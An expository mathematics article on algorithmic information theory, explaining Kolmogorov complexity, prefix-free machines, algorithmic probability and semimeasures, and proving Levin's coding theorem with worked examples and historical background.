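# Algorithmic Probability, Chaitin's Omega and the Complexity of Finite Objects

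## Programs, shortest descriptions and the halting problem

Algorithmic information theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called the object's Kolmogorov complexity. It dates from the 1960s and draws on Alan Turing's theory of what machines can compute and Claude Shannon's theory of how many bits it takes to send a message. An object's algorithmic probability is the chance that a computer fed random bits will produce it. Chaitin's Omega, named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is the chance that a computer fed random bits will ever stop running. Complexity and algorithmic probability are nearly interchangeable, and no program can compute either of them, or Omega, exactly.

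Two strings of 64 bits show what the theory is for.

```
0101010101010101 0101010101010101 0101010101010101 0101010101010101
1011000111001010 0111010000101101 1110011000011011 0101100011100100
```

A fair coin tossed 64 times gives the alternating string with probability 2^(-64), about one in 18 quintillion, and the irregular string with the same probability. Yet anyone who saw the alternating string would suspect the coin or the person reporting the tosses. In *Algorithmic probability*, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) trace this observation to Pierre-Simon Laplace. In about 1800, he saw that some simple process explains a long run of 1s better than chance does, although chance is as likely to produce it as any other string of that length. He had no way to quantify simplicity, however.

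Shannon entropy measures the information in a source of messages with known probabilities, not in any single message. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of sending the first ten billion digits of π. The digits 0 to 9 appear about equally often, so a code that relies on their frequencies needs at least log 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per digit (logarithms here are always base 2), or more than 33 billion bits in total. If the recipient has a computer, the sender can instead send a few lines of code that sum the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...) and print the first ten billion digits of the result.

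The same goes for the two coin strings. "Write 01 thirty-two times" is a complete recipe for the alternating string. For the irregular one, no recipe shorter than copying out all 64 bits comes to mind, though one may exist. To compare recipes by length, we have to fix the language they are written in, and the natural choice is one that can express every procedure a machine could carry out.

### Universal machines and the halting problem

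Here, a string is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s. Under a fixed encoding, strings can represent any finite object, such as a number or a novel. A program is a string that a machine takes as input to produce an output.

The standard machine is the one Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads or writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines the next action from the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. It halts when the table has no rule for that state and symbol. Each table is finite, so one can write it as a string and number the machines T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on by putting these strings in order. A universal machine takes a number i and an input p, reconstructs table i, and imitates T_i on p, so it can compute anything the other machines can. Bédard lists Python, C, Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft among the other systems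 that can compute exactly the same functions.

Some programs never halt. The halting problem is to determine, for any machine T_i and any input j, whether T_i eventually stops on j. Turing proved that no general method can do this. Suppose a program H gave the right answer for every pair. Then we could build a machine D that takes a number i, runs H to find out whether T_i halts on input i, and does the opposite. If T_i halts, D loops forever, and if T_i does not halt, D prints 0 and stops. D is itself a Turing machine, so it appears in the list of machines as some T_d. But then D halts on input d exactly when it does not halt on d, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

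Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but no amount of waiting proves that a program still running will run forever. We can run all programs in this way by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. This technique, called dovetailing, eventually finds every program that halts.

### The length of the shortest program

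Fix a universal machine U, the reference machine, and write |p| for the number of bits in p. The plain complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt:

C(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

No string has a complexity much above its own length, because one of the machines U can simulate copies its input to its output. So C(x) ≤ |x| up to a constant, which here and throughout depends on the machine but not on the string. We cannot in general find the shortest program by trying them all in order of length, because of the halting problem. A short candidate may still be running after a year, with nobody able to tell whether it will ever stop and print x. Kolmogorov noted in 1965 that for this reason his complexity cannot be effectively calculated.

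Plain complexity is the easier definition to grasp, but it fails when used to define probabilities. Ray Solomonoff, the American researcher who first worked out these ideas, wanted to weight each program p by 2^(-|p|), the probability that |p| coin tosses produce p, and then give each string the total weight of its programs. With plain programs, this total is infinite for every string x. Some machine ignores its input and prints x. If r is the prefix that makes U imitate this machine, then r followed by any string is a program for x. The 2^n continuations of length n each give a program of weight 2^(-|r|) · 2^(-n), so together they contribute 2^(-|r|). Every length n contributes this same amount, so the sum over all lengths is infinite.

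Bédard traces the fault in plain machines to the blank cell after the program. The head can move past the last bit, find a blank, and so detect where the program ends. The blank therefore acts as a third symbol, and it gives the machine the program's length, which the count of bits leaves out.

The solution is to give the machine only bits as input. Its reading head never moves backward, and the program is whatever the head has read when the machine halts. Suppose U halts after reading 10110. Then a longer string that begins with 10110 cannot be a program, because U stops before it reaches the extra bits. The programs therefore form a prefix-free set, meaning that none is the beginning of another. Chaitin arrived at this condition in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975) by thinking of a computer as the decoder at the receiving end of a communications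 line. The programs are code words, and the decoder must be able to separate them without gaps between them.

Information theorists had long known how much room a prefix-free code has. Kraft's inequality is the rule that for any prefix-free set of strings the weights 2^(-length) add up to at most 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that obeys this limit is the list of lengths of some prefix-free set. Four codewords make a small example:

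| Codeword | Weight | Share of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 |

The stream 0111010110 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110, and a reader can cut it at each point as soon as the last bit of a codeword arrives. The right-hand column gives the proof of the inequality. Each codeword gets the interval of numbers whose binary expansion begins with that codeword, which has width 2^(-length). Two such intervals can overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, which the condition rules out. Since the intervals do not overlap and all lie between 0 and 1, their total width is at most 1. The converse follows by assigning intervals from left to right, in order of increasing codeword length. In the example the weights add up to exactly 1, so a fifth codeword would not fit.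 The set 0, 1, 10 has weights adding up to 5/4, so it must violate the condition, which it does because 1 is the beginning of 10.

Kraft's inequality makes Solomonoff's sum finite, because it bounds the total weight of all halting programs by 1. These weights can be interpreted as probabilities. If a fair coin toss supplies each bit the machine reads, then 2^(-|p|) is the probability that the machine reads exactly the program p and halts. The probability that it never halts is 1 minus the total weight.

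From here on, U is a universal machine of this prefix-free kind, and the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program on which U outputs x and halts. A program must now indicate where it ends, which takes extra bits. To supply 64 arbitrary bits, a program can first give the number 64 in binary, 1000000, preceded by six 0s to show that six more digits follow the leading 1. This preamble takes 13 bits, so the total is 77 bits, plus the fixed instructions that interpret them. Up to additive constants, K(x) is at most n + K(n) for a string of length n, and Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, bounds K(n) by log n + 2 log log n. Prefix-free and plain complexity therefore differ by at most the order of log n.

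### Changing the reference machine

Solomonoff saw early on a problem with any measure of this sort. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, quotes his account of what he called the "information packing problem", which asks how few bits can hold a given body of data. The absurd answer was always one bit, because one can define "1" to mean that data. Someone who wants the irregular 64-bit string to count as simple can build a machine that prints it on reading a single 1.

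The invariance theorem limits the damage. For every prefix-free machine T there is a constant c_T such that, for all strings x at once,

K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + c_T,

where the subscript names the machine that runs the programs. To prove it, let r be the fixed prefix after which U imitates T, so that U(rp) = T(p) for every program p. Choose p to be the shortest program for x on T. Then rp is a program for x on U, and its length is |r| + K_T(x). Put c_T = |r|, which does not depend on x, and the proof is complete. If V is a second universal machine of the same kind, the argument works in both directions, so K_U(x) and K_V(x) never differ by more than some fixed amount, the invariance constant of the pair. The same proof covers plain complexity.

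The length of r depends on how U identifies the machine it should imitate. Chaitin's U reads 0s until it meets a 1; if it has read i zeros, it imitates machine number i on the rest of the tape. Identifying machine 1000 this way takes 1001 bits, while Bédard's shorter encoding takes 19. The proof allows either encoding but requires T's own program to follow the prefix unaltered. Bédard describes a machine that can imitate every other machine but needs the program written as a run of 1s, which turns a 20-bit program into more than a million symbols. The theorem fails for this machine. Here, "universal machine" always means one that needs only a fixed prefix to imitate another machine.

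The theorem is of little use for very short strings. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English text of his 1965 paper, called it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100. He guessed that reasonable choices of machine would disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is negligible for the text of *War and Peace* but exceeds the entire length of a 64-bit string, so invariance alone does not establish that the alternating string is simpler than the irregular one. It does for long enough strings. If the alternating string is extended to a million bits, only the repeat count in its program changes, and 500,000 takes 37 bits in the self-delimiting style above, where 32 took 11. A typical irregular string of a million bits needs a program of about a million bits, and the gap between the two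 programs grows with length until it exceeds any fixed constant.

Kraft's inequality also limits how far one can choose a machine to favour particular strings. A one-bit program uses half of the total weight available. Two would leave no room for any others, so a universal prefix-free machine can have a one-bit program for at most one string.

### Most strings have no short program

A typical irregular string needs a program about as long as itself, because there are too few shorter programs to produce every string. There are 2^n strings of length n. The number of programs with fewer than n − c bits is at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1, and each program outputs at most one string. So at least 2^n − 2^(n−c) + 1 strings of length n have complexity n − c or more. With c = 0, this means that at least one string of every length has no program shorter than itself. With c = 2, more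 than three quarters of the strings of length n have complexity n − 2 or more. A string is incompressible if it has no program noticeably shorter than itself, and nearly all strings are incompressible.

The shortest prefix-free program for a typical string is longer still. Chaitin showed that only a fraction of about 2^(-k) of the strings of length n have K(x) below n + K(n) − k, so most need a program nearly K(n) bits longer than the string itself, with the extra bits conveying its length.

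Compressible strings are easy to find. The number 2^(2^(2^(2^2))) has 65,537 binary digits, and one line of code can print them all. Incompressible strings are common, but the counting argument does not identify any of them, and the halting problem rules out checking a candidate by running every shorter program to see whether one prints it.

Counting programs answers the coin puzzle. Fewer than one in 1,024 of the 64-bit strings have a program that saves more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a billion have one that saves more than 30. These bounds hold for every machine because the count does not depend on U. The alternating string is as probable as the irregular one, but it belongs to the tiny class of strings with short descriptions, which a fair coin almost never produces. The observer must choose the machine before seeing the tosses, because a machine built afterwards can give any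 outcome a short description.

### Who introduced what

Solomonoff was the first to use shortest descriptions in this way, as part of a search for a general theory of induction. Bayes's rule revises the probability of a hypothesis in the light of data, but it needs a prior probability, which he hoped to derive from simplicity. History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory* dates his first report to February 1960. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, work from the version of November 1960, in which a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits receives probability 2^(-n). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so he multiplied the weight of each string of length k by (1 − ε)^k, a repair that Gács and Vitányi call ad hoc. The report already dealt with dependence on the machine. The published version, Solomonoff (1964), in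 *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offers four models of induction and, according to its abstract, few rigorous results. Complexity appears in this work only as an auxiliary quantity.

Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933, came to the idea independently. In the 1965 paper he asked what it could mean to speak of the information in *War and Peace*, or in the heredity of a species of roach, when there is no sensible probability distribution over possible novels or possible roaches. He proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the invariance theorem appears in the paper as the "Fundamental theorem". He later acknowledged Solomonoff's priority and began citing him in 1968. Until then, hardly anyone had noticed Solomonoff's work. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin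 (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, attribute the later attention to Kolmogorov's fame and his clear definitions and proofs.

Chaitin, the third inventor, started from the question of what makes a string random, and his 1966 paper on the length of programs ends with a proper definition of complexity. In the mid-1970s, Chaitin, in the 1975 paper, and Leonid Levin, in Moscow, moved to prefix-free programs. Hutter credits Levin with the main part of this change. Levin had learned of Solomonoff's work from Kolmogorov but, according to Gács and Vitányi, struggled with its informality and built his own framework instead. In a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin, he gave algorithmic probability the exact form that Solomonoff's papers had been working towards. In 1974 he published the coding theorem, which relates that probability to the length of the shortest prefix-free program.

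## How random programs assign a probability to every string

Suppose the prefix-free machine U starts with no program, and each time it is ready to read a bit, a fair coin toss determines that bit, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. U either halts and outputs a string or runs forever, because it stops reading and computes forever or because it reads forever. The algorithmic probability of a string x, written m(x), is the probability that U halts with x as its output.

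The tosses spell out any given program p with probability 2^(-|p|), and the prefix-free condition ensures that no run contains two programs. The probabilities of the different programs for x therefore add up:

m(x) = Σ 2^(-|p|), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x.

Chaitin gives an equivalent description, in which coin tosses fill an infinite program tape before U starts. U reads as far as it needs to, and the tosses beyond that point do not affect its output.

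Coin tosses would produce the 33 billion bits needed for the first ten billion digits of π with a probability of about 2^(-33 billion). When the tosses are the input to U, they only need to produce a program that prints those digits. If such a program takes 2,000 bits, m gives the ten billion digits a probability of at least 2^(-2000). Bédard pictures this as a monkey sitting at a computer instead of a typewriter.

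Every string x has a positive probability m(x), because U has at least one program that outputs it. The shortest such program contributes 2^(-K(x)), so m(x) is at least that large. The values of m add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 strings can have a probability above 1/1,000.

### A machine small enough to work out by hand

The table describes a toy machine completely.

| Tosses read | Result | Probability |
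|---|---|---|
| 00 | outputs "0" | 1/4 |
| 010 | outputs "1" | 1/8 |
| 0110 | outputs "1" | 1/16 |
| 0111 | outputs "0" | 1/16 |
| 100 | outputs "1" | 1/8 |
| 101 | outputs "11" | 1/8 |
| 110 | runs forever | 1/8 |
| 111 | runs forever | 1/8 |

None of the eight inputs is the beginning of another, and their probabilities add up to 1, so every sequence of tosses starts with exactly one of them. Adding the rows for each output gives

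m("0") = 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16,
m("1") = 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/8 = 5/16,
m("11") = 1/8.

All other strings have probability 0 on this machine. The outputs "0" and "1" are equally probable, although K("0") = 2 and K("1") = 3, because "1" has three programs whose combined probability makes up for the difference in complexity. The string "11" also has complexity 3, but it appears less than half as often as "1" because it has only one program. On a universal machine every string has infinitely many programs, but by the coding theorem the long ones cannot raise m(x) above 2^(-K(x)) by more than a constant factor.

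The toy machine is not universal, because it can output only three strings and so cannot simulate every other machine. Its values are computable because the table lists every program and shows which inputs make the machine run forever. Nobody can draw up such a table for U, because the halting problem is undecidable.

### Approaching the values from below

U can still run all programs by dovetailing, where stage t runs every input of up to t bits for t steps. When a program p first halts with output x, we add 2^(-|p|) to a running total for x. Each total can only grow, and it converges to m(x) because every program that halts does so at some stage.

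Suppose the toy machine's six programs halt after 3, 4, 6, 9, 20 and 5,000 steps, in the order shown here, and the person running them has not seen the full table.

| Stage | Program that halts | Bound on m("0") | Bound on m("1") | Bound on m("11") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 6 | 101 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 010 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
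| 20 | 0110 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 1/8 | 11/16 |
| 5,000 | 0111 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 1/8 | 3/4 |

The bounds do not change between stages 20 and 5,000, so the observer might conclude that "1" is the more probable output. At stage 5,000, input 0111 halts and the bounds for the two outputs become equal. The bounds are exact from then on, but the observer cannot know this, because inputs 110 and 111 are still running, just as 0111 was at stage 4,999. As far as the observer can tell, either could still halt and add 1/8 to the bound for some output.

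A weighting with this property can be approximated from below, meaning that some program takes a string x and a stage number t and returns a fraction that never decreases as t increases and converges to the weight of x.

### Why the total stays below 1

The toy machine's probabilities add up to 3/4, because a quarter of all toss sequences make it run forever. U's probabilities also add up to less than 1, because one of the machines it can imitate runs forever on every input. If the prefix for that machine has 20 bits, U fails to halt with probability at least 2^(-20). So m is a semimeasure, an assignment of weights that may add up to less than 1, rather than a probability distribution over strings. The sum of m over all strings is Omega, the probability that U halts.

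Dividing every m(x) by this sum gives an ordinary distribution, but the quotient is harder to work with. Hutter and colleagues mention that the correction introduces other theoretical weaknesses, and the second table gives an example. Dividing the bound for "0" by the total at each stage gives 0.4 at stage 9, 0.36 at stage 20 and 0.42 at stage 5,000. The bound and the total both rise, so the quotient can rise or fall and does not give a lower bound.

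*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) proves a general reason for this. If a weighting is approximable from below and its total is exactly 1, then it is computable. Once the lower bounds add up to more than 0.999, less than 0.001 of weight is still to come, so every bound is within 0.001 of its final value. The same works for any other accuracy. The uncertainty about m therefore depends on the missing weight, because without knowing how much probability goes to endless runs, we can't know how much is still to come from slow programs.

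### One weighting that dominates all the others

A weighting q dominates a weighting w if there is a constant c > 0 such that q(x) ≥ c · w(x) for every string x. The constant can be tiny, but it must be the same for all strings. The toy machine's m gives "00" probability zero, so it does not dominate any weighting that gives "00" a positive probability, even one in a billion.

No computable semimeasure dominates all the other computable ones. Given a computable q, a program can search for a string x_1 with q(x_1) < 1/4, then a new string x_2 with q(x_2) < 1/16, and so on with q(x_k) < 4^(-k). The search always succeeds because the values of q add up to at most 1, so they become arbitrarily small. Let w be the function that gives each x_k the weight 2^(-k) and every other string 0. This w is computable and adds up to 1, but w(x_k) is more than 2^k times q(x_k), so no constant multiple of q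 bounds w on every string. Zvonkin and Levin (1970), in *The complexity of finite objects*, cite the lack of a universal computable measure as one reason for admitting weightings that are only approximable from below. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* compares this to sets of strings. Some sets whose members a program can list, such as the set of halting programs, encode all other such sets, but no set whose membership a program can decide encodes all the other decidable sets.

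By the same argument, dividing m by Omega gives a function that cannot be approximated from below. The result sums to exactly 1, so if it could be approximated from below, it would be computable and could not dominate, but it does dominate because it is a constant multiple of m.

The wider class does contain a dominant semimeasure. The proof takes a weighted average of all the semimeasures that can be approximated from below, giving each a positive weight. Listing these semimeasures is the difficult part. Programs are easy to list, and any program might be a procedure that takes a string and a stage number and returns a lower bound. But many programs return bounds that add up to more than 1, and no test can rule them all out, since a program's total may stay within 1 for a billion stages before exceeding it. Gács avoids the need for a test by trimming each program's output to keep the total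 at or below 1.

Each program i gets a weighting μ_i that starts at 0 for every string. At stage t, we run program i for t steps on each of the first t strings and take the largest value it has returned so far for each string. If these values add up to at most 1, they become the new μ_i. Otherwise μ_i stays as it was and never changes again, because the values never shrink. The result is always a semimeasure approximable from below, and if program i correctly approximates a semimeasure from below, μ_i equals that semimeasure. So the list μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, ... contains every semimeasure approximable from below, most likely many times over, and nothing else.

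Now mix them:

ξ(x) = μ_1(x)/2 + μ_2(x)/4 + μ_3(x)/8 + ...

The shares add up to 1 and each μ_i has a total of at most 1, so the total of ξ is also at most 1. A program can approximate ξ from below by adding the first t terms at stage t, using the current approximation of each. No term is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ 2^(-i) · μ_i(x) for every i and x, which means that ξ dominates every semimeasure on the list.

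To carry this over to m, Bédard shows how to build a machine T that outputs each x with probability exactly ξ(x) when its input comes from coin tosses. T runs the approximation of ξ. Each time the bound on ξ(x) rises by some amount, T reserves for x the next free stretch of that length on the line from 0 to 1. The line is long enough because the total of ξ is at most 1. Meanwhile T reads its tosses as the binary digits of a point on the line. Once the digits so far confine the point to a stretch reserved for x, T prints x and halts. The probability of this is the total length reserved for x, which is ξ(x). Now U can imitate T after some prefix r, so each program q for x on T gives a program rq for x on U, and

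m(x) ≥ 2^(-|r|) · ξ(x) ≥ 2^(-|r| - i) · μ_i(x).

Therefore m dominates every semimeasure approximable from below. Since m is itself such a semimeasure, ξ also dominates m, so the ratio of m to ξ stays between two positive constants for all strings.

The construction of T works for any μ_i in place of ξ, so each semimeasure approximable from below is the output distribution of some machine that runs on coin tosses. Conversely, the output distribution of any such machine can be approximated from below by running all its programs in turn. These semimeasures are therefore exactly the distributions over strings that a machine with a fair coin can generate. Chaitin's version of U mixes these distributions directly. The number of leading 0s picks the machine to imitate, so random tosses select machine 0 with probability 1/2, machine 1 with probability 1/4 and so on, and then feed it a random program.

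### What dominance is worth in numbers

If we apply the construction to a semimeasure μ without going through ξ, the constant depends on how simple μ is. According to Hutter and colleagues, the constant is about 2^(-K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that approximates μ from below.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and 100 bits are enough to describe the process that produces a record of 10,000 tosses. A typical record has probability about 2^(-4690) under the true distribution and 2^(-10000) under the assumption that the coin is fair. Without any information about the bias, m gives the record a probability of at least about 2^(-4790). This bound is lower than the true probability by a factor of about 10^30, or 0.7 percent per toss. The loss per toss is smaller for longer records, because only the number of tosses in the description changes. For a record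 of 20 tosses, the guarantee is nearly worthless, because a lower bound below 2^(-100) excludes almost nothing.

Dominance only gives a lower bound on m(x), so m(x) can be far larger than the true probability of x. Gács shows that this rarely happens when x is drawn from the true distribution P. The average of m(x)/P(x) is then at most the sum of all the values of m, which is at most 1, so the ratio exceeds 100 with probability at most 1/100. A large ratio is therefore a reason to doubt that x came from P.

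He illustrates this with an example from Levin. In some country the ruling party wins 30 elections in a row with just over 99 percent of the vote, and in every second election the digit after the 99 matches a digit of π. Honest counting would give every sequence of 30 digits probability 10^(-30), so the government can reply that this sequence is as likely as any other. A critic who had bet on π beforehand would have won at odds of 10^15 to 1, but nobody makes such a bet. Using the ratio m(x)/P(x) doesn't require a bet in advance. A weighting that takes every second digit from π and treats all values of the other digits as equally likely gives the observed results weight 10^(-15). Since m dominates this weighting, the ratio is at least 10^15 times a constant.

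Whether this argument is convincing depends on the constant. Since 10^15 is about 2^50, the argument works for 30 elections only if U can express the rule about π in fewer than 50 bits, which is not many. With 300 elections the factor would be about 2^498, and the argument would still be strong if the rule took 400 bits to describe.

### Outputs that begin with x

The definition of m treats x as a finished output. A sequence that is still growing, such as a daily weather record, has no last bit, so the relevant probability is that an output begins with x. This probability is defined using a monotone machine, which writes its output bit by bit, cannot erase anything and need not ever halt. M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine begins with x when coin tosses supply the input. It equals the sum of 2^(-|p|) over the programs p that make the output begin with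 x, excluding any p that extends another such program so that the sum does not count the same tosses twice. Solomonoff based his theory of prediction on M.

The toy machine's output begins with 1 if it prints "1" or "11", so M("1") = 5/16 + 1/8 = 7/16. The two continuations have M("11") = 1/8 and M("10") = 0. Their sum is 5/16 less than M("1"), and this shortfall is the probability of printing a single 1 and nothing more. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, identify the difference M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1) in general as the weight of the programs that print x and then no further bit. M is thus a semimeasure in a slightly different sense from m, as its values add up to at most 1 over the strings of any one length, while those of m add up to at most 1 over all strings together.

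Suppose now that input 110 makes the toy machine print 1s forever. The values of m stay the same, because the run still never halts, but M gains 1/8 for every string of 1s, however long. Similarly, if "print 1 forever" has a 30-bit program on a universal machine, then M is at least 2^(-30) for every string of 1s. But m must approach 0 as the string grows, because its values over all these strings add up to at most 1. Zvonkin and Levin use their analysis of M to derive an older theorem by de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro, which states that a machine with a source of random bits can generate a particular infinite sequence with positive probability only if an ordinary program can generate it too. Suppose M is above 1/100 for every beginning of the sequence. Fewer than 100 strings of each length can have M that high, so a program that lists them needs only a finite amount of extra information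 to follow the right one.

M(x) is at least m(x), up to a constant factor. Gács gets a bound in the other direction by applying dominance to the product M(x)m(n), where n is the length of x, with n written as a string. For each n, the values of M over strings of length n add up to at most 1, so the products over all strings add up to at most the sum of the m(n), which is also at most 1. The product is therefore a semimeasure, and it is approximable from below, so m dominates it. In bits, −log m(x) exceeds −log M(x) by at most K(n), up to a constant. For a string of a million bits, Hutter's bound on K(n) is about 29 bits.

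Like m, M dominates every semimeasure of its own kind that is approximable from below. Mixing all these semimeasures with positive weights also gives a dominant semimeasure. Wood and colleagues show that every M that comes from coin tosses on a universal monotone machine is such a mixture, and that every such mixture is the M of some universal machine, except possibly at the empty string.

The class of all dominant semimeasures is larger than the class that universal machines produce. On a universal machine, some programs print x and then nothing more. Wood and colleagues prove that these programs contribute at least a fraction c · 2^(-K(n)) of M(x), where n is the length of x and c is a positive constant that does not depend on x. If we take a dominant semimeasure, set the weights of "0" and "1" to 1/2 each, and halve the weights of all longer strings, the result is still dominant. But it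 leaves no weight for outputs that stop before the first bit, so no universal machine produces it. Dominance alone is enough to prove that predictions with M converge to the truth, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra property of semimeasures produced by universal machines brings any advantage.

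## Why frequent outputs have short programs: the coding theorem

Every program for x adds to m(x), so a string could be frequent because it has one short program or because it has a great many long ones. Levin's coding theorem shows that on a universal machine a frequent string always has a short program as well. There is a constant c, which depends on U but not on x, such that for every string x

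−log m(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log m(x) + c.

Chaitin proved the theorem independently and, according to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, gave some of the credit to N. Pippenger.

The left-hand inequality is the earlier bound m(x) ≥ 2^(-K(x)), which holds because the shortest program for x is one term in the sum that defines m(x). The right-hand inequality limits how much the infinitely many other terms can add. The definition of m does not by itself guarantee that their total is close to the largest term.

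### Many long programs and no short one

On some machines the right-hand inequality fails badly. Let T be a machine that reads 1,001 bits and prints only the first. If the bits are coin tosses, T prints "0" half the time, so −log of the probability is 1, but every program for "0" on T has 1,001 bits.

A universal machine avoids this because it can run a decoder that replaces the many long programs for a string with a single short one. Gács remarks that the relation "was not obvious in advance", since an outcome might have high probability only because it has many descriptions.

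Suppose x has 1,024 programs of 30 bits each on U. Their total weight is 2^10 · 2^(-30) = 2^(-20), the same as that of one 20-bit program, so by the theorem x has a program of at most 20 + c bits. In general, if a string has k programs of n bits, it also has one of n − log k bits, up to a constant (Banerjee, 2026, *A Geometric Coding Theorem*).

A simple counting argument comes close to this. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), a paper on control systems, uses it to explain why a string with many programs is easier to describe. By Kraft's inequality, U has at most 2^30 programs of 30 bits or fewer, so at most 2^20 strings can have 1,024 or more of them. Dovetailing lists these strings, and 20 bits are enough to give the position of x in the list. But a program that uses the list must also state the numbers 30 and 10, which takes another 16 bits in the self-delimiting code used earlier.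 For programs of a million bits, the two numbers take up to 39 bits each, and this overhead keeps growing with the length. The coding theorem replaces it with a constant, and to prove the theorem we need one list of codewords that works for all lengths at once.

### Assigning codewords on request

The converse of Kraft's inequality gives a prefix-free code for any list of lengths whose weights add up to at most 1, but its construction assigns codewords in order of increasing length. The proof of the coding theorem cannot sort the lengths first, because they arrive one at a time while programs are still running. It must assign each codeword permanently before the next length arrives.

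Assigning codewords carelessly can make a later request impossible to meet. Suppose the first two requests are for 3-bit codewords, and we assign 000 and 100. Three quarters of the line from 0 to 1 is still free, but no 1-bit codeword is available, because 0 and 1 are both beginnings of codewords already in use.

The Kraft–Chaitin lemma guarantees that a program can always avoid such dead ends if the weights of all requests add up to at most 1. The program can then answer each request as it comes, with a codeword of the requested length, and keep the set prefix-free. To do this, it keeps a list of free stretches of the line. Each stretch consists of all the numbers whose binary expansion begins with some fixed string, and no two stretches on the list have the same length. At the start the list holds only the whole line.

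A request for a codeword of length l needs a stretch of length w = 2^(-l). At least one free stretch must be that long. Otherwise the free lengths would be different powers of 2 below w, which add up to less than w, and the requests, including this one, would have a total weight above 1. The program takes the shortest free stretch that is long enough. If its length is exactly w, the program assigns it to the request. If it is longer, the program cuts it into pieces of length w, w, 2w, 4w and so on up to half of the original, assigns one piece of length w to the request and returns the others to the list. The returned pieces differ in length from one another, and from every other stretch on the list because the program chose the shortest one that was long enough. The free lengths are therefore still different powers of 2.

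Four requests, for codewords of 3, 1, 3 and 2 bits, use up the line completely.

| Request | Codeword given | Free stretches left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 000 | 001, 01, 1 |
| 1 bit | 1 | 001, 01 |
| 3 bits | 001 | 01 |
| 2 bits | 01 | none |

### The proof

We run all programs by dovetailing and keep a rising lower bound on m(x) for each string x. Whenever the bound for x first exceeds a power of 2, say 2^(-k), we request a codeword of length k + 1 for x. If the bound passes several powers of 2 in one jump, we request a codeword only for the largest.

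To apply the lemma, we have to show that the weights of all these requests add up to at most 1. Let 2^(-k) be the largest power of 2 that is strictly below m(x). The bound for x eventually exceeds 2^(-k) but never exceeds the next power up, so the shortest codeword requested for x has k + 1 bits. All earlier requests for x were for longer codewords, and no length occurs twice. The weights of the requests for x therefore add up to less than

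2^(-(k+1)) + 2^(-(k+2)) + 2^(-(k+3)) + ... = 2^(-k),

which is less than m(x). Summed over all strings, the requests weigh less than the sum of all the m(x), which is at most 1. The lemma then gives every request a codeword.

Now build a machine F that decodes these codewords. F repeats the whole process from the beginning, including the dovetailing, the requests and the assignment. It reads another bit of its input only when the bits read so far are the beginning of a longer codeword that it has already assigned. When they match a complete codeword, F prints the string for which that codeword was requested, and halts. Since 2^(-k) is the largest power of 2 below m(x), we have m(x) ≤ 2^(-k+1), so the shortest codeword for x has

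k + 1 ≤ −log m(x) + 2

bits. If r is the prefix that makes U imitate F, then r followed by this codeword is a program for x on U, and

K(x) ≤ −log m(x) + 2 + |r|.

So the same constant c = |r| + 2 works for every x, because r describes only the procedure, not x. Gács cuts the line from left to right without a list of free stretches, which adds 4 bits instead of the 2 added here.

The proof depends on waiting until the bound reaches a new power of 2 before reserving another stretch for x. If we reserved one at every small rise, in proportion to the rise, everything would still fit on the line, but x would end up with many short stretches and no long one, as it did at the start. Waiting ensures that each new codeword has at least a quarter of the weight x has accumulated so far. The older codewords for x are wasted, but together they take up less room than the newest one.

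### The 1,024 programs again

For a string with 1,024 programs of 30 bits and no others, the requests depend only on how many of these programs have halted.

| Programs halted | Lower bound on m(x) | Codeword requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^(-30) | 32 bits |
| 2 | 2 · 2^(-30) | 31 bits |
| 3 | 3 · 2^(-30) | 30 bits |
| 5 | 5 · 2^(-30) | 29 bits |
| 9 | 9 · 2^(-30) | 28 bits |
| ... | ... | ... |
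| 513 | 513 · 2^(-30) | 22 bits |

The 513th program raises the bound just above 2^(-21). The remaining 511 raise it to exactly 2^(-20) but not above it, so there are no further requests. The eleven codewords have a total weight slightly less than 2^(-21), about half that of the programs they replace.

On U, the 22-bit codeword becomes a program of 22 + |r| bits. If r has more than 8 bits, which is likely for a procedure this elaborate, the new program is longer than the original 30-bit programs. The construction is useful for larger programs. If x has 2^500 programs of 1,000 bits, it gives one of 502 + |r| bits, which is still much shorter even if r takes 100 or 200 bits.

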